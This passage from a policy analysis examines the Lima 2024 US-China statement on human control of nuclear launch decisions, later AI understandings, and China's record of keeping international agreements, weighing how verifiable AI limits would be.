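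Americans have since described the commitment in stronger terms. In Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), Sullivan said that the two countries would ensure, as a matter of policy, that they never handed the launch decision to an AI. McGuire writes that they agreed a human would always make it. But the published wording only affirms the need for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. If Washington accused Beijing of breaking its promise, a Chinese official could cite that wording to argue that Xi never made one.

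### A year of negotiation

Before the talks with China began, Sullivan had suggested a broader requirement, "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In November 2023, as Biden and Xi prepared to meet in Woodside, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported signs that China was receptive. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, expected any agreement to be "low-hanging fruit", but the leaders left Woodside without one.

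Getting the sentence took about another year. Sullivan says China was slow to agree because its officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and because agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. China had also long resisted talks on nuclear arms, according to a report carried by ThePrint.

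Beijing had apparently rejected similar wording a few months earlier. That September, Seoul had hosted a conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter said that China had refused to sign a text from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether it had changed its position. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak to Beijing's decision-making.

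The United States had less to decide because the Biden administration had already made the commitment for its own forces in a national security memorandum that October (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that Xi criticized American export controls at the Lima meeting. Biden defended the controls, but Xi still accepted the nuclear launch statement. This is modest evidence against the claim that Beijing makes all cooperation on AI depend on access to chips.

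Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. No one disputes that the negotiation took a year, although Sullivan has an obvious interest in presenting the result as hard-won. Hawks can argue that if a sentence neither government had much reason to oppose took a year, a ceiling on compute with inspections could take far longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September forecast.

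### What the sentence leaves open

Neither government has published a definition of "human control". A government could use the phrase for a president who studies several sources of intelligence before giving an order, or for an officer who has two minutes to veto a launch that a computer has already prepared. These arrangements carry very different risks of an accidental war.

The sentence also applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Sullivan's earlier proposal covered command and control too. An AI system could therefore search satellite images for missile launches, judge whether an attack was under way and draft the response, as long as a person made the final choice.

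The statement doesn't require either country to tell the other what software its nuclear forces use. It grants no right to inspect and sets no penalty for violations. Sullivan classed it as nuclear risk reduction, which helps countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where. But a government that wants to know whether its rival has reduced the risk of a mistake still needs a way to check.

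### Why nobody outside can check it

Sullivan himself says that counting algorithms is very different from counting missiles and warheads. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo but not whether a person has to give the launch order. Neither government would willingly let the other's experts read its launch software, because if they learned how it recognizes a genuine order, they might also learn how to block or forge one.

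A single inspection wouldn't be enough anyway. Engineers could install an automatic mode after the inspectors left, or keep one switched off for years and activate it only in a crisis, when it would be most dangerous and the two governments would be least likely to admit each other's inspectors.

Even complete access to the software would not show whether human approval was a meaningful check. Suppose a warning system combines radar and satellite data, reports that an attack is almost certainly under way and recommends an immediate launch. The president has a few minutes to decide and no independent source of information. An inspector would find that a human formally makes the decision, as the rule requires, but to refuse, the president would have to reject the only evidence available.

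An army could test its own officers for this problem by slipping false alarms into exercises and counting how many they reject. If they approved ten out of ten, their approval would probably be a formality. Officers with even a one-in-three chance of catching each false alarm, independent of the others, would approve all ten less than 2 percent of the time, since (2/3)¹⁰ is about 0.017. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust the published result, because the army could warn its officers beforehand or report only the exercises that went well.

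An absence of accusations since 2024 would therefore be weak evidence that both countries have complied, because if one of them had secretly built an automatic system, the other might not have noticed.

### What a cheap promise proves

Even without an agreement, the United States and China both have good reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. A faulty automatic system could start a war by mistake, and the country that built it would be among the first to suffer. This resembles the 40 percent row in the earlier example with invented numbers, where a country doesn't benefit from cheating even if it goes undetected. The Communist Party, which guards its power so carefully, would also be unlikely to let a machine make its gravest military decision.

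A government that expects an enemy's first strike to kill its leaders might do so to be able to retaliate without them. AI could strengthen that motive because it gives armies less time to make decisions. Keeping the promise could then require a greater sacrifice than it did in 2024, and we can infer almost nothing from the Lima statement about what either government would do.

The nuclear launch statement shows that Washington and Beijing can endorse a common rule about AI and weapons while competing in both, which is evidence against the view that China will never agree to anything in this area. It is much weaker evidence about limits on frontier AI. Neither government had shown any wish to automate its nuclear launches, so neither had to give up a plan, whereas limits on frontier AI would require each to stop something it is spending heavily to do.

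McGuire goes further, calling nuclear launch "likely a class of one" even among military uses of AI, because he sees no other capability for which both governments would willingly give up AI's advantages. His prediction is about armed forces, so someone could accept it and still expect the two countries to agree about terrorists or escaped agents. But it makes the Lima statement a poor model for any agreement that would slow China's companies.

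The best reply is that first steps in arms control often demand little, which is why governments can take them. "You need to start somewhere," Sullivan said in Lima. By February 2026 he was himself calling the statement "relatively low hanging fruit" and arguing that Trump and Xi should build on it. There is some support for this view from 1963, when Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline Agreement, which limited no weapons, and soon afterward a treaty that banned some nuclear tests.

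McGuire uses the same history to argue the opposite. Both agreements came within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he attributes them to the fear it caused rather than to any habit of cooperation. One case isn't enough to show which explanation is right. People can also easily remember the small agreements that led to large ones and forget those that led nowhere. What the two governments did after Lima is a fairer test of Sullivan's argument.

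### The vote on nuclear command systems

Little came of the statement at first. Biden left office two months later, and Sullivan told reporters that he had no assurance that Trump would implement it. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. But *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and that nothing had followed by May 2026, eighteen months after Lima. In the paper, analysts Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler recommend that experts from both countries work out in concrete terms what human control of nuclear weapons would require, which had not yet been done.

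In the meantime, both governments had a chance to support a similar rule at the UN. On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It calls for human control and oversight of the systems governments use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces, including systems that use AI. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and three states without nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

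Neither vote broke the Lima statement, which covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers whole command and communication systems, where armies have many uses for AI. A government can also support a rule without wanting the UN to make it. The US delegation had objected to another resolution on military AI because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with that view.

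Still, the vote fits poorly with the assumption that China would be the one to back away. A year after Lima, the United States opposed a broader version of the rule, while China abstained. Chinese diplomats could cite this as a sign that American commitments don't outlast an election. But the abstention is weak evidence of China's own reliability, because it avoided both a quarrel with Russia and any new obligation.

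Wider negotiations have done no better. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi came back to military AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The public account of what they agreed comes from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day, which AsiaOne quotes. He described the understanding in three ways:

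- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI is the administration's term for AI.)
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first description is much broader than the other two. Operators can set the American Patriot missile defense system to intercept incoming missiles automatically. A rule about "any military decisions" might forbid that setting, while a rule about major operations probably would not. It's hard to believe that Trump meant to give up automatic interception, so the narrower descriptions are more likely to be right.

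All three also ask less of humans than the Lima statement does. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. If an AI system chose 500 targets and an officer approved the list after a minute's reading, a human would have been involved. American forces have already used AI in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, according to CNAS, and nothing in Bessent's account suggests that they would have to change how they work. A nuclear launch is plainly a major military action, so the understanding would cover it too, but on these words to a lower standard. (Bessent was speaking on television, and the leaders may have used more careful language.)

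The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's opinion, with no mention of military decisions or an agreement about them. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

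| | Lima, November 2024 | Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of humans | Control | Control and oversight | Involvement, in Bessent's words |
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Major military actions, and perhaps all military decisions |
| United States | Affirmed it | Voted against | Bessent announced it |
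| China | Affirmed it | Abstained | Xinhua reports only a general call for human control |

The omission has several possible explanations, and the evidence doesn't show which is right. Chinese officials may think that Xi's general phrase already covers military decisions. Bessent may have heard a general remark and reported it as an agreement. Or Beijing may have accepted the idea in private without wanting to bind its army in public. After Lima, both governments published nearly identical English sentences, so each could quote the other's words. An American official who wanted to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding could quote only Bessent's description.

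AsiaOne reports that the understanding requires "other safeguards" besides human involvement, but doesn't say what they are. Neither government has said what makes an operation major, whether a cyberattack can count as one, or what the human must know before approving one. As with Lima, they have announced no way to verify compliance.

Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. He meant this as reassurance, but it also supports McGuire. An agreement that took away an AI capability both armies wanted would be a counterexample to McGuire's "class of one", but this understanding, as Bessent describes it, apparently lets both armies keep everything they have.

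The statement does give Sullivan's side some support. The Trump administration, which voted against the UN resolution, has now endorsed a rule of its own on AI and military force, together with China. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. If the dialogue takes place, officials could use it to define human control. Russia's presence would also ease one of the difficulties Sullivan described, because China could agree to a definition without separating itself from Moscow.

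### What would count as compliance or a breach

A system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human order would clearly breach the Lima statement. The United States would probably learn of one only from a defector, a stolen document or an intercepted test. A Chinese doctrine that transferred launch authority to a machine if the leaders were dead would also be strong evidence of a breach, though lawyers could argue that the leaders had made the decision in advance. An AI system that only warned of an attack or recommended a response would not break the rule as written, however much the president relied on it.

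Evidence of compliance is harder to produce, because no country can easily prove that it lacks a secret program. The most useful evidence would be specific and at least a little costly to give:

- Each government could publish a rule stating who must authorize a nuclear launch, and requiring that some of the information they receive does not pass through the AI system that recommends it.
- Their experts could agree on examples of what counts as human control and what doesn't.
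- Each could describe how it tests whether officers reject false alarms, without revealing the software or the results of particular exercises.
- Either could cancel a known project that would have removed people from part of the launch process.

A government could fake the first three, but a detailed false statement would be easier to expose than a vague one. If China published a detailed launch rule and a defector later produced an order that contradicted it, Washington could object to a specific contradiction.

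The Shenzhen understanding may be tested sooner, since militaries use conventional weapons and cyberattacks far more often than nuclear weapons. Stokes and Remler ask what would happen if an AI system attacked the wrong computer network, or if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with the other's. A single collision might not qualify as a major military action. After anything larger, a government that blamed its AI system would admit that it had broken the understanding, while one that said a human had approved the attack would accept responsibility for it. The government could explain itself through the incident channel, but the other government would still want to see records of who gave the order, and neither country has promised to keep any.

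## China's record of keeping agreements

Nobody outside China can tell whether it has kept the Lima promise on nuclear launches, but there is better evidence about several older promises. McGuire calls China's record on arms control commitments "poor", though he doesn't name one that it broke. Other hawks usually mention that China stole trade secrets, fortified islands and didn't make all the purchases it had promised.

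Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that agreements must be verifiable and enforceable, and that governments need the political will to act on violations (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026). These criteria are also useful for sorting China's promises, but the wording must be precise too, because nobody can check a promise that could mean several things.

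### Two promises at the White House

On September 25, 2015, Xi stood beside President Barack Obama in Washington and made two promises that hawks still bring up.

Under one agreement, neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies compete, though both could keep spying for national security. There were no inspectors, so Washington had to rely on its intelligence agencies and on security companies that investigate break-ins. Investigators can often trace stolen files to a group of hackers, but they have more trouble showing who ordered the theft or which company benefited.

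Hacking declined for a while. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer break-ins by the China-based groups it followed. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have been the only cause. The United States had indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking in May 2014, and it was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

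The improvement didn't last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later, the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign that had continued into 2018. China denied the accusation, and the men never stood trial. Still, the evidence that commercial theft resumed is fairly strong. Hawks can argue that Beijing only paused while it switched to more careful hackers. Another possibility is that Beijing held back while it feared sanctions and resumed the theft when that fear faded.

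Xi's other promise was about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China was building artificial islands. He said China did "not intend to pursue militarization". He made the remark at a press conference, without defining militarization or setting a deadline. Anyone with satellite images could check what followed. By December 2016 the Center for Strategic and International Studies had found anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands, and in 2022 the American admiral in charge of the region said China had fully militarized at least three of them.

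Beijing answers that a country may defend its own territory. That is hard to reconcile with what Xi said, and this is the clearest case here of China breaking its word. Satellites showed the weapons within fifteen months, so detection worked, but the United States had set no penalty for breaking the promise and was not going to fight over the islands.

### Trade

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it accepted a long list of commitments, some much more exact than others. It did fairly well on the exact ones. Its average tariff fell from about 15 percent to just under 10 by the end of the decade. In 2014 it lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and it dropped the quotas and export taxes the following year. (In 2025 it restricted rare earths again through export licenses, which it defends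 as a security measure.)

China was slow to keep other trade commitments. It had promised to open its card payment market to foreign companies by the end of 2006. It lost a WTO case over this in 2012, and American Express did not get permission to process payments in yuan until 2020. China also promised to apply to join the WTO's agreement on government purchasing as soon as possible. It made its first offer in 2007 and had still not joined more than fifteen years later. The Office of the US Trade Representative has called China's record as a WTO member poor.

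The WTO can penalize violations, but the process is slow. A country that wins a case can raise tariffs if the loser doesn't comply, but it gets no compensation for the losses it has already suffered. The rare earths dispute took about three years from complaint to remedy. A three-year violation of AI limits would last more than four times as long as an eight-month American lead.

The Phase One agreement of January 2020 should have avoided most of these problems. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. Both countries publish trade figures, and Washington could answer a violation with tariffs. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought less than 60 percent of the total it promised, and none of the extra $200 billion.

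The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain some of the shortfall, and many economists thought the targets were unrealistic from the start, so the missed targets don't prove that China signed in bad faith. The United States imposed no penalty when the two years ended and did not open a formal investigation until October 2025.

Heritage's analysts find a mixed record in the newer deals. China mostly kept the easily verified promises it made in Busan in October 2025. The purchases it agreed to at the Beijing summit in May 2026 looked less certain by September, when Harding cited a report that the sale of Boeing aircraft was "falling apart". China apparently feared depending on American support for the planes, because Washington could later restrict that support. Soybean purchases had only just picked up.

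Harding sees growing evidence that China is not upholding these commitments. But he was writing less than four months after the summit, and American farmers harvest soybeans in the autumn, so slow buying over the summer is weak evidence of a breach. He also doubted that the promised Board of Trade would be fully running before the leaders met again in September.

### A violation that air samples caught

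Hawks rarely mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. China agreed under the treaty to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of the gas had been rising for several years. A year later, another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. Beijing cracked down on the producers, and emissions soon fell back to about their earlier level.

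Private factories seem to have been responsible. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way if a Chinese company hid a training run from its own government. Foreign scientists could measure the gas because it drifted across borders, an advantage that data center inspectors would lack, but they still took about five years to notice the emissions.

### Germs and chemicals

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) is the fullest official American account of China's arms control record. The department uses "violation" when it has decided that a country broke its obligations, and "concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. In the unclassified text, it accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but reports only concerns about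 China.

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The convention bans holding germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification, so the same sample may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons program. The convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to fill in a form each year, and China has done so since 1989.

The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, China violated the Biological Weapons Convention for several years after joining it. China's declarations under the convention have never mentioned such a program or the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the department thinks China produced the weapons. The department has no information that China ever destroyed them. It is also worried about more recent toxin research at Chinese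 military medical institutions.

It is hard to say how much weight the State Department's compliance reports deserve. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that the 2020 edition offered little evidence, and the 2025 edition finds the United States in compliance with all its own commitments. But Beijing has done little to remove suspicions about its compliance. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had refused for the second year running to meet their American counterparts to discuss the issue.

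China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections, in 1997. When it joined, it admitted that it had once run a small offensive program, which it says it has dismantled. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, inspectors have made more than 300 visits to confirm what China declared.

American officials still have doubts, mainly about Chinese research on drugs that an army could use as weapons. In 2022 the State Department could not determine whether China had fully met its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

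China disclosed a past weapons program under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, but has disclosed none under the Biological Weapons Convention, which doesn't. This is only one comparison, and the US could be wrong about the biological program, but the difference is what we would expect if inspections make countries more honest.

### The alleged nuclear test

China stopped nuclear testing in July 1996 and then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) celebrates thirty years of restraint. In February 2026, DiNanno accused China of breaking the ban with a test on June 22, 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that the ground shakes less. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes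 this as the first time the United States directly accused China of violating the treaty.

The treaty organization's sensors had picked up two very small tremors, twelve seconds apart. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and that these tremors were far too weak to identify their cause with confidence. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR also found a small signal from the area of Lop Nur, China's old test site. An explosion could have caused it, but some earthquakes produce similar signals, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

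Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion inside a cavity in rock, makes the problem much worse. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies that estimated a cavity would reduce an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States carried out an experiment with ordinary explosives in October 2026 to learn how to spot such tests.

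China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, which Trump had announced in October 2025. The US case has other weaknesses. The State Department's unclassified report of April 2025, published almost five years after the alleged explosion, identified no new problem with China's testing, although the department may have kept some findings for the secret annexes. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM 2026) noted that no other government had confirmed the claim.

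But China has also made the question harder to settle. According to WTOP, the American official Christopher Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its Nevada site. The treaty provides for further checks on small explosions, but only after it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The accusation therefore remains unproven and should carry little weight for either side.

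The rule is very precise, but violators could still avoid detection by staying below the level that sensors can reliably identify. A ceiling on compute would have the same weakness. How much that matters depends on what a violator could gain from small violations. According to the National Academies, explosions under 100 tons are useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield devices.

### Why China refuses nuclear limits

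China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so it has not broken one. It has about 600 warheads and is producing more, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

According to the Arms Control Association, Beijing has rejected three-way nuclear arms negotiations since Trump proposed them in 2019, and would rather discuss a promise by nuclear powers not to use their weapons first. China's disarmament ambassador told a UN-backed conference that demanding Chinese participation was "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", the Associated Press reported in *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

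China has been a little more open to bilateral talks. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but Beijing suspended further talks in July 2024 in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. After the May 2026 summit, Trump reported a "very positive response" to the idea of denuclearization. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement about the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In October the two governments were discussing an American proposal to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Agreeing to the visits would be a considerable change for Beijing.

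McGuire's explanation starts from the Chinese military strategists who call arms control a "struggle". The word alone proves little, since Communist Party officials apply it to everything from border disputes to poverty. But the strategists also claim that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to the United States in arms talks, and this claim is more telling. One of Beall's hosts in Beijing told him much the same thing.

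DiNanno told senators that China, which New START did not bind, had used the years when the treaty limited Washington and Moscow to build up its own forces at an unprecedented pace. China's official policy is to keep its arsenal "at the minimum level required for national security", but *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that, according to US intelligence, China has put missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. A hawk would expect Beijing to use an American pause in AI the same way.

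But a government that thinks limits favor the strong has a reason to refuse them, rather than to sign them and cheat. This attitude is not unique to China. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If China is also waiting to catch up, McGuire's plan to widen the American lead in AI could make it less willing to accept limits.

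### Has China had its own missile crisis?

McGuire's other explanation is that China has never been through a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He writes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing of substance before that crisis in 1962.

McGuire's history leaves out the Antarctic Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1959, three years before the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty bans nuclear explosions and military bases on the continent and allows members to inspect each other's stations. The United States recently used that right at China's Zhongshan station, for the first time since 2012. Neither superpower gave up much in Antarctica, so McGuire could fairly say that they would restrict things they valued only after a fright.

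China also had a nuclear scare in 1969. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and in October most of China's leaders left Beijing for fear of a strike. China then held border talks with Moscow and later sought better relations with the United States, but it did not accept arms control. McGuire could answer that Xi was 16 and that no one in today's leadership had to manage the crisis. Even so, the episode is a reason to doubt that a frightening AI incident would by itself make Beijing accept limits, since it might instead look for allies and build faster.

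### What the cases have in common

The table sorts the promises by DiNanno's standard and by how precise they were.

| Promise | Precise? | Could outsiders check? | Penalty? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber theft, 2015 | Partly | Partly | Sanctions threatened | Less theft for a time, then more |
| Spratly Islands, 2015 | No | Yes | No | Broken |
| WTO, tariffs and rare earths | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slow | Largely kept, sometimes after a ruling |
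| WTO, government purchasing | No | Yes | No | Still unfulfilled |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Available, not used | Missed by a wide margin |
| Beijing purchases, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | In doubt by September |
| CFC-11 | Yes | Yes, after years | Yes, on paper | Broken by factories, then repaired |
| Biological weapons | Partly | No | Weak | US suspicions, past and present |
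| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, at declared sites | Yes, on paper | Largely kept, with US doubts |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Not the smallest | No | Disputed |

China cut its tariffs, obeyed the rare earths ruling, shut down a banned industry and let in chemical weapons inspectors, so the claim that it always cheats is plainly too strong. The rival explanation, that vague and unchecked promises fail, fits better but is incomplete. China broke its Spratly promise openly, and it missed the Phase One targets even though they were exact and public. In both cases the United States knew what had happened and did little about it. Checks would protect Washington only if it was prepared to act on the results.

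Hawks can accept all this and still argue that China may keep its word only when doing so requires little sacrifice, or when others catch it cheating and punish it. The same could be said of many governments, but it is enough to justify refusing any limit on AI that Washington couldn't check.

The sample is also too small to support a firm conclusion. Four of the promises were precise, checkable and backed by some penalty: the specific WTO rules, the ban on CFC-11, the chemical weapons treaty and Phase One. China largely kept three of them, counting one where it corrected a violation. Even if these four were a random sample of all such promises, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share China keeps would run from about 19 to 99 percent.

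These cases aren't a random sample, either. Hawks remember broken promises and could add others, such as those Britain says China broke in Hong Kong, but promises that China quietly keeps without anyone checking go unreported. There is also a bias in the other direction, because governments tend to accept inspections of things they have no wish to hide. China may have opened its chemical plants to inspectors mainly because it no longer wanted chemical weapons.

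These promises also didn't require China to stop building anything it considered central to its future power. The closest comparison is a cap on its nuclear arsenal, which Beijing has refused even to negotiate. That refusal is better evidence for McGuire's prediction that China would reject strict limits on AI than for his prediction that it would sign them and cheat. Cheating would be more likely under a loosely worded agreement, which Beijing could sign without expecting to give up much.

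## Whether limits would bind a democracy more than an autocracy

An agreement on limits would give the United States and China the same obligations on paper, but Dodge and Hochberg expect the United States to comply more than China, because only American institutions would enforce them. Their argument would apply even if Beijing were no more dishonest than Washington, since a government that can hide a violation has less to lose by committing one.

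### How the same rule could restrain two countries differently

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above some amount of compute, and each government secretly asks one of its companies to exceed it. In the United States, the company's lawyers would ask what law allowed the run, because executives could face prosecution if none did. Engineers could refuse to take part or tell a reporter. Competitors that had stopped their own projects could sue, and members of Congress could hold hearings and cut off funding. A president could classify the project, but the next president might expose it.

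A Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse its government. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, newspapers can't publish what the censors forbid, and an engineer who told a foreigner about a violation could go to prison under the laws on state secrets and espionage. Even warning colleagues can bring trouble. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, for spreading rumors after he told other doctors about a new disease in December 2019. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes the leaders of China's AI companies as quietly building tools and leaving the debate about society's future to others.

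Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run that lasts eight months, McGuire's estimate of the American lead. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of telling an outsider, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 80 percent. If fear cuts each person's monthly chance to 1 in 20,000, the chance of a leak falls to about 8 percent. If 2,000 people knew, it would be about 55 percent even at that lower rate.

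The contrast is one of degree. A secret American court first approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006, and the public got proof only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked it. China has leaks too. In 2019 The New York Times obtained some 400 pages of internal documents on the mass detention of Uyghurs, and in 2024 someone posted the files of i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese security agencies. But the Uyghur documents came out more than two years after the mass detentions began, and a leak that late would be little help against a violation that needed only eight months.

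### The Soviet biological weapons program

The best-documented case of what hawks fear is the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded the program it already had. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

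In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year but couldn't prove them. Proof came largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons program, and defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

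*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, draws on this history and recommends that Washington talk to Beijing but sign nothing. It argues that complying countries "never saw the defection coming". This is slightly overstated, given the American suspicions of 1980, but those suspicions made little practical difference because they didn't stop the program.

The Soviet record also suggests that the invented leak rates above may be too high. If 1,000 people understood the program's purpose (another invented figure), one defection, Pasechnik's, in seventeen and a half years works out at about 1 in 200,000 per person per month. That is a tenth of the lower rate in the example. Chinese AI researchers have far more foreign friends and job offers than Soviet germ scientists had, so Beijing would probably find secrecy harder. Chinese authorities seem aware of this. The Wall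 Street Journal reported in 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

The case is weaker, though, as evidence that a treaty can disarm a democracy. President Richard Nixon had given up America's offensive biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The United States would have gone without these weapons anyway. An American company that stopped training frontier models would give up something it badly wanted, so an undetected Chinese violation could harm the United States more than the Soviet violation did.

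Dodge and Hochberg also mention that a party that complies stops learning about the forbidden technology, while a violator keeps learning. Under a limit, American developers could still study their existing models, but they would know less and less about what a secret Chinese model could do.

### What studies of treaties have found

Political scientists have tested whether democracies keep their agreements better than other states, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of agreement. The result closest to the hawks' claim comes from *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007), which compared how warring states behaved on matters such as the treatment of prisoners and the use of chemical weapons. Democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference for other states.

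But Morrow also found that countries enforce these treaties by responding to violations with their own, and that they do so more reliably when both enemies have ratified. A democracy may therefore comply only until it sees the other side cheating. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives qualified support to the idea that democracies obey such laws when they expect the enemy to do the same. This is reassuring only about violations that Washington can detect.

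Wartime alliances also test whether democracies keep their word more often than autocracies. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states honored about 75 percent of the alliance commitments they made between 1816 and 1944. Non-democracies broke their commitments more often, but so did major powers, which she argues lose less by doing so. The United States and China are both major powers. Nieman and Gibler dispute the finding about democracy. They find that democracies are no more reliable than other states after accounting for peaceful surroundings, which help countries become democratic and also make alliances easier to honor.

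Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, separated the effects of elections and the rule of law, which people often conflate. She studied countries that had accepted an optional International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for imports and other ordinary transactions. She estimated how likely each country was to break the rule in a given year between 1982 and 1995, allowing for economic pressures. Democracy made almost no difference, but moving from a fairly low rule-of-law score to a fairly high one (2.3 to 5.7 on a six-point scale) cut the chance of a violation by 45 percentage points.

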